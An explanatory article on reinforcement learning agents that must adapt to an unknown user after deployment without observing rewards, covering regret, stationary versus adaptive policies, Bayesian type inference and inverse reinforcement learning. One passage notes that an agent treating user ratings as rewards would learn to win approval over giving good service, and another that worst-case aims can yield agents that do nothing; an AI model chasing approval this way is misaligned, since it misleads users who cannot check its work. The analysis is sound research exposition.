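# Adapting an AI agent to an unknown user when no reward is observed after deployment

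## What problem does an agent face when its new user gives it no reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. Developers can supply rewards while they build the agent, since they run the simulator and decide what counts as success. The people who later use the agent rarely supply them. A virtual assistant or a driving system then works for someone whose tastes and habits it does not know, and it can observe what that person does but receives no score for its own actions. Researchers study how much an agent can learn about a new user from behaviour alone, how it should act on what it learns, and what the user loses if it treats everyone alike.

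This problem can arise in ordinary driving. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2019) mentions a driver who prefers scenic routes to fast ones and wants extra support when driving manually in confusing situations. An agent trained to save time would serve this driver badly, and because it observes no reward after deployment, it would not see a drop in reward that could alert it to the problem.

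### States, actions, rewards and policies

In a small example game, a person and a software helper move around a five-by-five grid. One cell holds apples and another holds pears, and neither ever runs out. The person likes some fruits and dislikes others, and the helper should gather what the person likes without getting in the way. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) used a game of this kind, with a simulated person, for their experiments in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*.

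The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the positions of the two players, so there are 25 × 25 = 625 possible states. An *action* is the helper's next move: one step up, down, left or right, or staying in place. In Ghosh and colleagues' version, an action succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the player lands in a random neighbouring cell. The rules therefore fix only the probabilities of the next state, called *transition probabilities*. The *reward* adds the value of any fruit the helper collects, subtracts 5 if the helper is in the person's cell, and subtracts 2 if it is in a cell directly beside the person.

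A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, given what the agent has seen. It may include chance, such as "go left with probability 0.7, otherwise stay". Comparing policies requires a total of rewards over time, in which a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 37% as much. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

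A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Two positions on a grid meet that requirement if the helper already knows the person, but not if the person is a stranger, because where the person walked earlier is evidence about what they like, and the positions leave it out.

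### A hidden user type and two phases

Ghosh and colleagues represent everything that distinguishes one user from another with a hidden parameter θ, the *user type*. On the grid, θ is a pair of numbers between −1 and +1, the value of an apple and the value of a pear. A user with θ = (+1, −1) loves apples and dislikes pears just as strongly, while a user with θ = (−0.5, −0.5) mildly dislikes both. Θ is the set of all possible types. The helper faces a decision process, M(θ), that depends on the user's type.

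The type enters M(θ) in two places. One is behaviour. The user acts too, according to a policy of their own, and from the helper's side the user's steps are part of how the world moves:

T_θ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π^U_θ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The left side is the probability that state s′ follows when the helper takes action a in state s. On the right, b ranges over the user's possible actions, π^U_θ(b | s) is the probability that a user of type θ picks b in state s, and T describes the physical rules that apply once both have chosen. Suppose that moves never fail, and that an apple lover steps left from a certain cell with probability 0.9 and a pear lover with probability 0.2. If the helper stays where it is, the user will end up one cell to the left with probability 0.9 if they love apples and 0.2 if they love pears. The transition probabilities differ even though the grid and the helper's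 action are the same.

The type's other place is the reward, R_θ(s, a). Picking an apple earns +1 with one user and −1 with another.

The agent can learn something about the reward because θ affects both the reward and the user's behavior, and the agent observes the behavior. If θ affected only the reward, an agent that never sees rewards would have no evidence about θ.

During training, the agent meets a limited number of user types and observes both the users' actions and the rewards. After deployment, it meets one user, whose type may not have appeared in training, and observes that user's actions but no rewards. The reward still exists, since the user is still pleased or annoyed by what the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares this to a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards,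 but its task is the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

Ghosh and colleagues assume that the agent knows the general form of T_θ and R_θ. It can therefore work out how a person with any given pair of fruit values would walk, and lacks only the user's two values. They also assume that the agent does not influence the user's behaviour, so the simulated person on their grid plans a route as if the agent were not there. Real people step aside, wait to see what the agent will do, or leave the apples to it, but ignoring these reactions makes the problem simple enough to prove theorems about.

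### Best response and regret

For a user of type θ, the value of a policy π is the discounted total that it earns on average over all the chance events:

J_θ(π) = E[ R_θ(s₁, a₁) + γ R_θ(s₂, a₂) + γ² R_θ(s₃, a₃) + … ]

The *best response* to that user is the policy with the highest value, and the *regret* of any other policy is the distance by which it falls short:

π*_θ = argmax_π J_θ(π)

Regret_θ(π) = J_θ(π*_θ) − J_θ(π)

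Take a helper that goes to the apples and picks one at every step, and ignore the walk there, failed moves and collisions. With a user of type (+1, +0.5) and γ = 0.99 it earns 100. Nothing could earn more, so its regret is zero. With a user of type (−1, −0.5) the same policy earns −100, while a helper that touched no fruit would earn 0. Now its regret is 100. (The formal definition takes rewards between 0 and some maximum, and the grid has negative ones, but this is harmless. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's total by c/(1 − γ), and the differences stay put.)

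The agent cannot compute its own regret after deployment, because the formula depends on the true θ. Researchers can compute it in a simulation, where they choose the user's type themselves. Zero regret is seldom a sensible target, because the best response uses full knowledge of the user from the first step, whereas an agent that starts without that knowledge will usually lose some reward while it learns.

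A policy has a different regret for each user type, so comparing policies requires a way to summarize these regrets. Averaging them requires some idea of how common each type is. Ghosh and colleagues instead look for the policy whose largest regret over all types in Θ is as small as possible. This protects unusual users and needs no statistics about the population, but a type that hardly anyone belongs to may determine how the agent treats everyone else.

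### Unknown habits and unknown goals

Researchers use the phrase "cooperating with an unknown partner" for two rather different situations. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, illustrate the first with a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several bystanders rush to help, but none of them knows who has a phone, who has learned first aid or who runs fast, and they do not all speak the same language. Stone and colleagues call their goals "perfectly aligned", since they all want the same thing and each knows it. But the bystanders don't know each other's abilities and habits.

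An assistant may not know its new user's goal. On the grid, suppose that every user values apples and pears at +1 and that the helper learned this in training. After deployment it receives no reward signal, but it can still calculate the reward, so it only has to work out where this person tends to walk. If the values differ from user to user, the helper can no longer calculate the reward. It might predict the person's every step and avoid every collision, but still collect fruit that the person hates.

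The absence of reward therefore hurts an agent much more when users' goals vary. Coordinating well with strangers on a task everyone understands is weak evidence that an agent can discover what a stranger wants.

The boundary between ad hoc teamwork and adapting to an unknown user is not perfectly sharp in the literature. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists a common objective among the field's defining assumptions, but allows teammates to have additional aims that do not conflict with the shared task. Its example is a spontaneous football match in which forwards have a bonus for goals and midfielders a bonus for assists. It reserves the name *zero-shot coordination* for the narrow case in which every player always receives an identical reward. The survey also places much of the work on personalising agents for people under ad hoc teamwork.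 This fits in that the agent and user have never practised together, but it fits less well with the assumption of a common objective, because the user's private wishes define the task rather than add to a known one.

The model M(θ) can represent users who differ only in their habits and users who differ in their goals. If R_θ is the same for every θ, only habits vary. Ghosh and colleagues use such a case to prove that a policy that ignores the user's past behaviour can have arbitrarily large regret. In their fruit grid, the goal varies.

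### A fixed network and a fixed response

Developers commonly freeze an agent's weights before release, so the numbers that training adjusted inside its neural network no longer change. An agent can be called fixed in this sense, or in the sense that its policy gives the same response in the same state, whatever happened before. An agent can have either property without the other, and a good deal of confusion about whether a deployed agent "can adapt" comes from treating them as the same.

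Ding classifies policies by their inputs. A Markov policy uses only the current state, while a general policy uses the whole history of states, actions and rewards. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a policy "Markov" if it depends only on the latest state and "stationary" if its rule does not change over time. Here, a *stationary policy* has both properties. After deployment, the history no longer includes rewards, but it still includes the states and the user's actions, which an *adaptive policy* uses.

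Suppose the helper and the person stand in the same two cells on two afternoons. On one afternoon the person has already walked past the apples ten times without taking any, and on the other the person has already picked ten. A stationary policy assigns the same probabilities to the helper's actions both times, while an adaptive policy can send the helper to the apples in one case and away from them in the other.

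An agent can adapt to a new user without changing its weights. One network that Ghosh and colleagues trained takes 52 numbers as input. Fifty encode the positions of the two players, and the other two are the current estimate of the user's fruit values. The weights stay fixed after training, but a separate procedure revises the estimate as the user acts. When the estimate changes, the network can choose a different action in a state it has met before. An agent that observes no reward has to adapt through this kind of memory anyway, because the usual reinforcement learning methods for adjusting weights need a reward.

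An agent that already knew its user would not need memory. Ding notes that in an ordinary Markov decision process whose rules stay the same over time, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. When θ is hidden, there may be no such policy, because the problem becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent cannot observe part of the state. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) bases the assistant's policy on the entire history because any earlier action may be evidence about the user's goal.

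### Why the reward disappears and what remains

The most obvious reason an agent gets no reward from its new user is that nobody computes it. In a simulated orchard, one line of code adds up the fruit, but in a kitchen no instrument measures how much somebody enjoyed an apple. There may also be nobody around to judge, as with the plant-watering agent in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), which should keep watering properly while the owners are away.

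The agent could ask the user for rewards, but an agent that requests a rating after every step is a nuisance, and an accurate reward would have to count that against it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) models this drawback by letting the agent push a button that makes rewards visible but giving it a penalty while the monitoring is on. Ghosh and colleagues similarly call supplying rewards during use "difficult/expensive/disruptive".

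Even if the user gives ratings, a rating records approval at one moment, which is not quite what the reward represents. The user may be polite or in a hurry, or may not find the bruised apple at the bottom of the basket until the next day. An agent that treated ratings as rewards would learn to win approval, which differs from good service when the user cannot easily check the work.

The agent also can't reliably score its own behaviour. It could put its best guess of θ into the reward formula and compute a score, but if it wrongly believes the user loves pears, it will give pears full marks. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* reports that agents that learn to predict rewards where they can see them may extrapolate wrongly to places where they can't, possibly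 leading to unsafe behaviour. The remedy tried there is to make the agent cautious where the predicted reward is uncertain. Those agents still see a reward some of the time, whereas an agent in the two-phase setting sees none after deployment and must extrapolate from the users in training to a new person.

The agent can still learn from everything else the user does. Actions are the easiest evidence to collect, since people produce them anyway. Fern and colleagues study a computer user who clicks through folders to reach a file. The assistant does not know the destination, but each click makes some folders more likely and others less likely, and it can offer a shortcut before the user arrives. Corrections are rarer and more specific, as when the person takes the pear out of the basket and puts it back. Words can be more direct still, as when the person says "no more pears". None of these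 is a score, so the agent has to make assumptions about how each relates to θ, and those assumptions can be wrong. A person who walks past the apples may dislike them, may not have noticed them, or may be saving them for later.

### Where the model comes from

The assistance model is the oldest of the lines of research that bear on this problem. Fern and colleagues first presented it at a conference in 2007 and gave the full account in 2014. Their assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not the goal, which determines both the reward and the user's behaviour. Regret measures how much worse the assistant does than an oracle that knows the goal. In 2010 Stone and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never met, a problem they called *ad hoc teamwork*. They proposed testing a candidate agent by substituting it for a random member of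 a competent team and comparing scores across many teams and tasks. Ghosh and colleagues studied the exact setting described above in 2019 and 2020, with rewards in development, none after deployment and a continuous range of user types. They knew that they could treat it as a POMDP, as Fern and colleagues had done, but they separated the estimate of the user's type from the choice of action because this made performance guarantees easier to prove. The drawback is that an agent built this way acts on its current best guess without weighing how uncertain the guess is, or whether a different action would teach it more about the user.

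## How badly can a policy do if it never adjusts to its user?

A stationary policy can lose nearly all the available reward with some users. Ghosh and colleagues use a very small game, from the longer 2019 version of their work, to prove that even the best stationary policy can have arbitrarily large regret. The game is weaker evidence for adapting than it looks, because an adaptive agent also does badly in it.

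### A game that ends at the first mismatch

The game has two states, "gold" and "end". The user and agent start in gold, and at every step they simultaneously pick one of two actions, a₁ or a₂. Each step in gold earns a reward of 1, whatever the agent does. They stay in gold until their actions differ, which moves them permanently to end, where the reward is 0. One type of user always picks a₁ in gold, and the other always picks a₂. The reward is the same for both types, so the agent only has to match the user's action.

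An agent that knows the type matches the user forever and earns 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

A stationary policy is in the same state, gold, at every step that matters. All it can fix is a probability p of picking a₁. With a user who always picks a₁, its value V satisfies V = 1 + γpV, since it earns 1 now and, with probability p, faces the same situation one step later. Solving this for each user gives

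J₁ = 1/(1 − pγ) and J₂ = 1/(1 − (1 − p)γ)

Raising p helps with one user and hurts with the other, so the larger of the two regrets is smallest at p = ½, where the policy flips a coin at every step. This policy earns 1/(1 − 0.495), or about 1.98, with either user, and its regret is about 98. As γ approaches 1, the best response's earnings grow without limit while the coin flip never earns more than 2, so the regret also grows without limit, which completes the proof. Ghosh and colleagues add that the gap grows with the reward per step, but changing that reward only changes the units.

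Acting at random is an old way to compensate for a lack of memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed including random policies when an agent must act without working out the hidden state. Here it works poorly because the agent chooses at random again after every success, so the pair are still in gold at the eighth step less than 1% of the time.

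The coin flip is also "best" only in a narrow sense. A policy that always picks a₁ earns 100 with one type and 1 with the other, so it averages 50.5 if the types are equally common. Its largest regret is 99. The coin flip's largest regret is less than one point lower, but its average reward is more than 48 points lower.

### What an adaptive agent would earn

Ghosh and colleagues do not calculate what an adaptive agent would earn in their game, but the calculation is short. Suppose the agent remembers everything but starts out knowing nothing about its user, so its first action is a guess. If the guess is right, the pair stay in gold, and the agent can repeat the action forever and earn 100. If the guess is wrong, the agent earns 1 and the game ends, so it learns the user's type too late to use it. On average it earns (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, so its regret is 49.5.

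Every policy, including an adaptive one, can have arbitrarily large regret in this game, so the game cannot show that adapting prevents large regret. At γ = 0.99, the totals that a policy earns with the two users add up to at most 101, whatever its probability of opening with a₁, so it earns 50.5 or less with at least one of them. The adaptive agent's regret is γ/(2(1 − γ)), which is 49.5 at γ = 0.99 and 499.5 at γ = 0.999, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

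The adaptive agent halves the worst regret, from 98 to 49.5, but it doesn't need to watch the user to do so. An agent that flips a coin once before the game and sticks to the result earns the same 50.5. Much of the regret of 98 therefore came from the agent forgetting its own last move, not from ignoring the user.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives an even shorter example of unavoidable regret. Two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if the objects differ. One possible teammate always fetches the first object and another always fetches the second, so any policy has some regret with at least one of them. The task lasts a single step, so the policy can't learn which teammate it has before acting. Wang and colleagues therefore try to make the worst regret small but don't expect to make it zero.

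Adapting becomes valuable in the gold game after either of two small changes. The first is to let the agent watch one user action before its own actions count. An adaptive agent can then copy that action and earn 100 with either user. The best stationary policy still earns 1.98 because it cannot use the observation.

Suppose instead that failure is temporary, and that after a mismatch the pair spend one step in the end state and then return to gold. An adaptive agent makes at most one mistake and loses one step's reward, so its regret stays below 1 however close γ is to 1. At γ = 0.99, it earns 100 from its return to gold onward. The coin flip keeps making mistakes and earns about 67 at the same γ. Its regret is then about 33, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In this version of the game, a policy must adapt to avoid arbitrarily large regret.

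Adapting helps when early mistakes can be undone, or when some evidence arrives before the first harmful action. If an assistant offers a computer user a shortcut to the wrong folder, the user loses a moment and the assistant learns something. It may learn just as much from sending a confidential file to the wrong person, but too late to prevent the harm.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the general obstacle as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven), another to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent has no information about which is which. Most guarantees of low regret avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for example because the environment resets from time to time. Some instead redefine regret to compare the agent with the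 best policy starting from the agent's current state. By that measure, an agent stuck in Hell has zero regret, since no action would help. Plaut and colleagues keep the stricter definition and let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) tested a forgiving case, in which an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep answering until it was right, losing one point for each wrong answer. With new pictures, the trained policy often gave a wrong answer and then repeated it at every step, because its answer depended only on the picture, which had not changed. A variant that ruled out rejected answers and tried the next most likely one did better on new pictures, although the two were equally good on the training pictures. The variant could tell that an answer was wrong because the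 episode continued. An agent that receives no reward after deployment needs a comparable sign from the user's behaviour.

### Three aims for a single policy

A developer who can release only one stationary policy has to decide what "best" means when users differ. In the earlier apple-picking example, now without pears, half of the users value an apple at +1 and the other half at −0.4. The helper stands beside the apples and can pick one at every step, and γ is 0.99.

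| Policy | Total with a user who likes apples | Total with a user who dislikes them | Average | Worst total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at every step | 100 | −40 | **30** | −40 | 40 |
| Pick at 70% of steps | 70 | −28 | 21 | −28 | **30** |
| Pick nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 100 |

A developer who wants the highest average reward picks at every step. One who wants the highest worst-case reward never picks, and one who wants the smallest worst-case regret picks at about 70% of steps (the exact optimum is five in seven). In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trace the equal-weight average to Laplace's "principle of insufficient reason", the worst-case reward to Abraham Wald's maximin principle, and the worst-case regret to Leonard Savage.

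If fewer than two users in seven liked apples, picking nothing would also have the best average. A policy with a high average can still give one group of users nothing. Dennis and colleagues compare a policy that earns 75 in each of five situations with policies that earn 100 in four of them and 0 in the fifth. The uneven policies have a higher average, 80, but if the situations are five equally common kinds of user, one user in five gets no help. A developer who minimises the largest regret chooses the policy that earns 75 every time, because its regret is never more than 25.

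Maximizing worst-case reward (maximin) is the aim that most easily produces an agent that does nothing. Doing nothing has a known, harmless result, while almost any action displeases someone, and the more varied the users are, the more likely it is that someone will hate any given action. How much everyone else would benefit doesn't count. Dennis and colleagues give a case where one policy always earns 0 and another earns 100 in one situation and −1 in the other. Maximin selects the first policy, giving up a possible 100 to avoid losing 1.

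A user whom nothing can please causes a further problem. If such a user yields −50 whatever the helper does, every policy has a worst total of −50, and the developer has no basis for choosing among them. Regret handles this case better because every policy has zero regret with that user, since none could have done better.

Regret can also be large for unrealistic users. In Wang and colleagues' work on training against difficult teammates, the hardest teammates can be those who cooperate well with one exact style of play and sabotage all others. Their regret is large because they do well when paired with their best response, but the agent is unlikely to meet anyone like them. A compromise policy can also suit no one. For example, the helper that picks at 70% of steps gives too few apples to people who like them and still gives plenty to people who don't.

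The other aims can also lead to inaction if likes and dislikes balance out. In their grid experiment, Ghosh and colleagues chose two stationary policies as the best for all users, one by average and one by worst-case regret, and both avoided all fruit.

The choice of aim also matters for policies with memory. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agents met nine simple partners, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that plays at random. The agent trained for average reward averaged 8.54, with a largest regret of 4.97. Training for least regret lowered the average to 8.23 and the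 largest regret to 3.79. Training for worst-case reward gave an average of 7.69 and a largest regret of 9.

That last agent mostly defected. The worst partner always defects, and no agent can earn more than 3 from it in three rounds, so training concentrated on that partner and the agent hardly learned how to play with a cooperative one. Villin and colleagues point out that a policy could do just as well in the worst case and better with everyone else. Some of the harm from a worst-case aim therefore arises because it ignores all the other cases, and a developer could reduce that harm by using a second aim to choose among policies that do equally well in the worst case.

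Caution did not have this effect in the other experiment, a cooking game in which two players share a cramped kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. With partners it had not met in training, the agent trained for worst-case reward averaged 196 points, compared with 151 for the agent trained on an even mix of partners. It also did better with the worst partner. This is probably because the agent could make soup even with the worst training partner, so doing nothing was never the safest option.

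### When one response is enough

A policy that never adjusts to its user can still have zero regret if the same actions are best for every plausible user. Suppose all users like apples, some at +0.2 and others at +1. Picking apples at every step is best for all of them, so its regret is zero. If a few users dislike apples, at −0.05, the same policy has a regret of 5 with them. The regret of a fixed policy therefore depends on how often differences between users change the best action, and how much worse the wrong action is when they do.

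Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, call two partners *strategically equivalent* if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. An agent needs only one response for partners who are equivalent. For example, a driver needs to know which side of the road other people drive on, but not where they are going, because their destinations do not change how to drive safely among them.

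The definition is slightly stricter than zero regret requires, because the types need only have one best response in common. In a small game from the same paper, one player chooses A or B and the partner chooses C, D or E. A succeeds with C and E, and B succeeds with D. A partner who picks D exactly half the time is not equivalent to one who always picks C, because A and B do equally well with the first partner and only A does well with the second. But A is a best response to both partners.

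Lauffer and colleagues computed these groups of equivalent partners for several small kitchens in *Overcooked*, the cooking game on which Villin and colleagues based their kitchen task. In one kitchen, the cooks had to put in an onion exactly one step after a tomato, and there were two groups, depending on who fetched which vegetable. In another, called Coordination Ring, the cooks walked around a central counter and had to avoid blocking each other. There was only one group there, even though the cooks could use different routes and pots, because each cook could see where the other was going and respond without knowing anything about the other in advance.

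A stationary policy can also respond in this way, because the state includes the user's current position, so a helper can step aside when it sees someone approaching. It falls short when the current state omits something important. When Lauffer and colleagues let the pot block the cooks' view of each other in the onion-and-tomato kitchen, the number of groups rose from two to six, because the cooks now also had to agree on timing.

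These results cover skilled partners who share a known goal, not users with different tastes. They still matter for choosing a test. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that agents trained without human data can cooperate well with people in *Overcooked* because its kitchens rarely force players to choose between incompatible plans at the same moment. A high score in such a kitchen may therefore be weak evidence that an agent can adapt.

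### The case for a policy that never adjusts

Stationary policies have advantages. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, an early paper on agents that cannot see the whole state, notes that policies without memory perform fairly well in many such tasks. People can also learn what a stationary policy does and plan around it. Someone who knows the helper always goes to the apples can collect the pears.

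A stationary policy is also easier to test. On the five-by-five grid, it is a table with 625 rows, one for each state, and a tester can read all of it. An adaptive policy may respond differently to every history, and ten user moves can form 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, different sequences. Testing is more manageable if the design, like that of Ghosh and colleagues, reduces the history to two estimated fruit values. If a tester tries each value in steps of 0.1, there are 441 possible pairs of estimates and about 276,000 combinations of estimates and state. Checking them all would test the choice of action, but the tester must still check whether the estimates are accurate.

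The best stationary policy can be hard to find, even if testing a given policy is easy. Michael Littman proved that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard when part of the state is hidden, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Perhaps the strongest argument for a stationary policy is that it cannot misread its user. Suppose the apple-picking helper instead judges each new user's type once, at the start, and then gives the best response to that type. If it is right with probability q, it earns 100q on average with users who like apples and −40(1 − q) with users who dislike them. The average over both groups is 70q − 20. A helper that is always right averages 50, compared with 30 for one that picks apples at every step. At q = 0.6 the average is only 22, and the helper must be right more than about 71% of the time to do better on average than picking apples at every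 step.

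## How can an agent infer what a user wants from behaviour alone?

An agent can judge a new user's type by comparing how well each possible type predicts what the user does. It starts with a *belief*, a probability for each type, and revises this belief after every action. If the user takes action b in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of type θ:

P(θ | s, b) = π^U_θ(b | s) · P(θ) / Σ_θ′ π^U_θ′(b | s) · P(θ′)

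On the right, P(θ) is the probability before the action, and π^U_θ(b | s) is the probability that a user of type θ would take that action. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. According to Mirsky and colleagues, this update is the dominant way to infer types in ad hoc teamwork, and researchers commonly start by giving every type the same probability.

### How fast the evidence adds up

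Suppose a user is equally likely to be an apple lover or a pear lover, and takes a step that apple lovers take with probability 0.8 and pear lovers with probability 0.3. The probability that the user is an apple lover rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. A second such step raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. The arithmetic is easier in odds, because each step multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Three steps therefore raise the odds from 1:1 to about 19:1.

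A step that both types of user take equally often multiplies the odds by 1, so the agent learns nothing from it. If the apples and the pears are at the end of the same corridor, the user can walk down it a hundred times and the agent's belief will stay at 50%. The first step after the corridor divides may be enough for the agent to tell which type the user is.

An apple lover takes three steps in a row toward the apple only about half the time. A step the other way has probability 0.2 for an apple lover and 0.7 for a pear lover, so it divides the odds that the user is an apple lover by 3.5. At the average rate, an apple lover needs five or six steps to bring the odds to 19 to 1. A pear lover takes three steps in a row toward the apple 2.7% of the time, and the agent is then 95% sure of the wrong type.

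Evidence can help an agent before it is that sure. In the earlier example, half of the users valued an apple at +1 and half at −0.4, and a helper that always picked apples averaged 30. Suppose the helper first watches whether the user takes a particular step, which users who like apples take with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.3. If it picks apples only after seeing that step, it averages (0.8 × 100 − 0.3 × 40)/2 = 34, ignoring the time spent watching.

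Two assumptions in this calculation are questionable. The first is the starting belief. If only one user in ten loves apples, the same three steps leave the agent 68% sure, not 95%. The second is that the steps are independent given the user's type. If the user went left three times because a chair blocked the way right, the agent has mistaken the chair's effect for three separate pieces of evidence about which fruit the user prefers.

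### Users who make mistakes

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every action under every type. If the agent assumed that people always take their best action, one slip would rule out the true type for good. Most researchers instead assume a *noisily rational* user, who usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones:

π^U_θ(b | s) = exp(κ Q_θ(s, b)) / Σ_b′ exp(κ Q_θ(s, b′))

Q_θ(s, b) is the value of action b to a user of type θ, including the rewards it leads to later. The number κ measures how consistent the user is. The user picks at random when κ = 0 and almost always picks the best action when κ is very high. Because of the exponential, a fixed advantage in value multiplies an action's odds by a fixed factor.

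In this example, an apple lover values an apple at 1 more than a pear, and a pear lover values a pear at 1 more than an apple. The apple lover picks the apple 73% of the time at κ = 1 and 95% of the time at κ = 3. The agent cannot see κ, and a wrong guess distorts what it learns. In the table, an apple lover with κ = 1 takes a pear on the first trip, but has taken seven apples and three pears after ten trips.

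| κ that the agent assumes | Belief in "apple lover" after the first pear | Estimated preference for an apple over a pear after ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 2.82 |
| 1 (correct) | 27% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.28 |

An agent that overestimates the user's consistency, κ, gives far too much weight to the first pear. After ten trips it knows which fruit the user prefers, but it concludes from the three pears that the preference is very weak. If swapping a pear for an apple took time worth 0.5, this agent would wrongly decide not to swap. More trips of the same kind don't help, because they reveal only the product of κ and the strength of the preference. The agent needs to see the user trade off fruit against something whose value it already knows, such as a longer walk.

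The model also assumes that mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object that people err in systematic ways, so the same mistake recurs and biases the inference. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. On the grid, an apple lover might take a pear out of habit on ten trips in a row. An agent that assumes κ = 1 would then put the odds that the user is a pear lover at about 22,000 to 1. With a lower κ, the agent would become confident in the wrong answer more slowly, but no value of κ would correct the error.

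### Inverse reinforcement learning

On the fruit grid, the type is a pair of numbers, so there are more than two possible types, and the value of a step depends on where the user is heading. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward a person pursues from their actions. For the grid, Ghosh and colleagues chose a popular version, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

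The method describes each step by a few *features*, φ(s, b), and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them, θ · φ(s, b). On the grid the features record whether the user picked an apple or a pear, and the weights θ are the two fruit values. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and works out how a noisily rational user with those weights would behave:

Q(s, b) = θ · φ(s, b) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, b) V(s′)

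V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

π(b | s) = exp(Q(s, b) − V(s))

T gives the probability of each possible next position of the user. These equations resemble the usual ones for finding an optimal policy, except that the second replaces the best action's value with a "soft" maximum to which every action contributes. They describe the noisily rational user with κ = 1. Any other κ would only rescale the weights.

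Next, the algorithm computes how many apples and pears this imaginary user would collect on average and compares the totals with what the real user collected. It then moves the weights in the direction of the difference:

θ ← θ + η · (observed totals − expected totals)

The step size η is a small positive number. The algorithm repeats the whole cycle until the totals match.

In the ten fruit trips, the real user took seven apples and three pears, while the imaginary user, with both weights at 0, takes five of each. At η = 0.1, the differences of +2 apples and −2 pears move the weights to +0.2 and −0.2. The imaginary user now takes about six apples, so the next correction is about half as large. The weights settle near +0.42 and −0.42, which gives the gap of 0.85 in the table.

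Many different policies would collect seven apples and three pears. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random, to avoid assuming patterns that the data don't show. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still justifies the choice this way, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. "Causal" means that the imaginary user chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer show that when outcomes involve chance, a simpler version without this condition wrongly treats people as though they sought out gambles. The condition therefore matters on the grid, where moves fail 20% of the time.

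The original method needs a complete set of recordings. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a sequential version that suits an agent already at work. After each new recording, the algorithm computes what the imaginary user would have collected from the same starting position, corrects the weights once, and recalculates the policy. Ghosh and colleagues' helper starts with an estimate of (0, 0) and corrects it once after each 500-step episode, with a learning rate of η = 0.001. One strange episode therefore does little harm, but the helper learns nothing during an episode, and the runs lasted 1,000 episodes, or half a million user moves.

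In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), a teacher tries to infer what a student currently values from recordings of its behaviour, while the student keeps changing. The original method assumes that one constant policy produced all the recordings, so pooling old and new ones could give a reward far from the student's present one. The teacher instead relies on the newest recording and gets more out of it by correcting its estimate many times before the next one arrives. This makes the estimate more sensitive to chance behaviour in that recording.

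How quickly the estimate improves also depends on what the user does. Kamalaruban and colleagues found, in a driving simulator, that a learner improved much faster when a teacher picked informative demonstrations than when the teacher picked them at random. An ordinary user is not trying to teach and may spend weeks on routes that reveal very little about what they want.

Unlike Bayes' rule, this method produces a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. The helper's estimate is (0, 0) on the first day because it has no evidence, and it may also be (0, 0) after a thousand episodes because the user is indifferent to fruit. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can distinguish these cases because it keeps a probability for every possible reward, but Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments.

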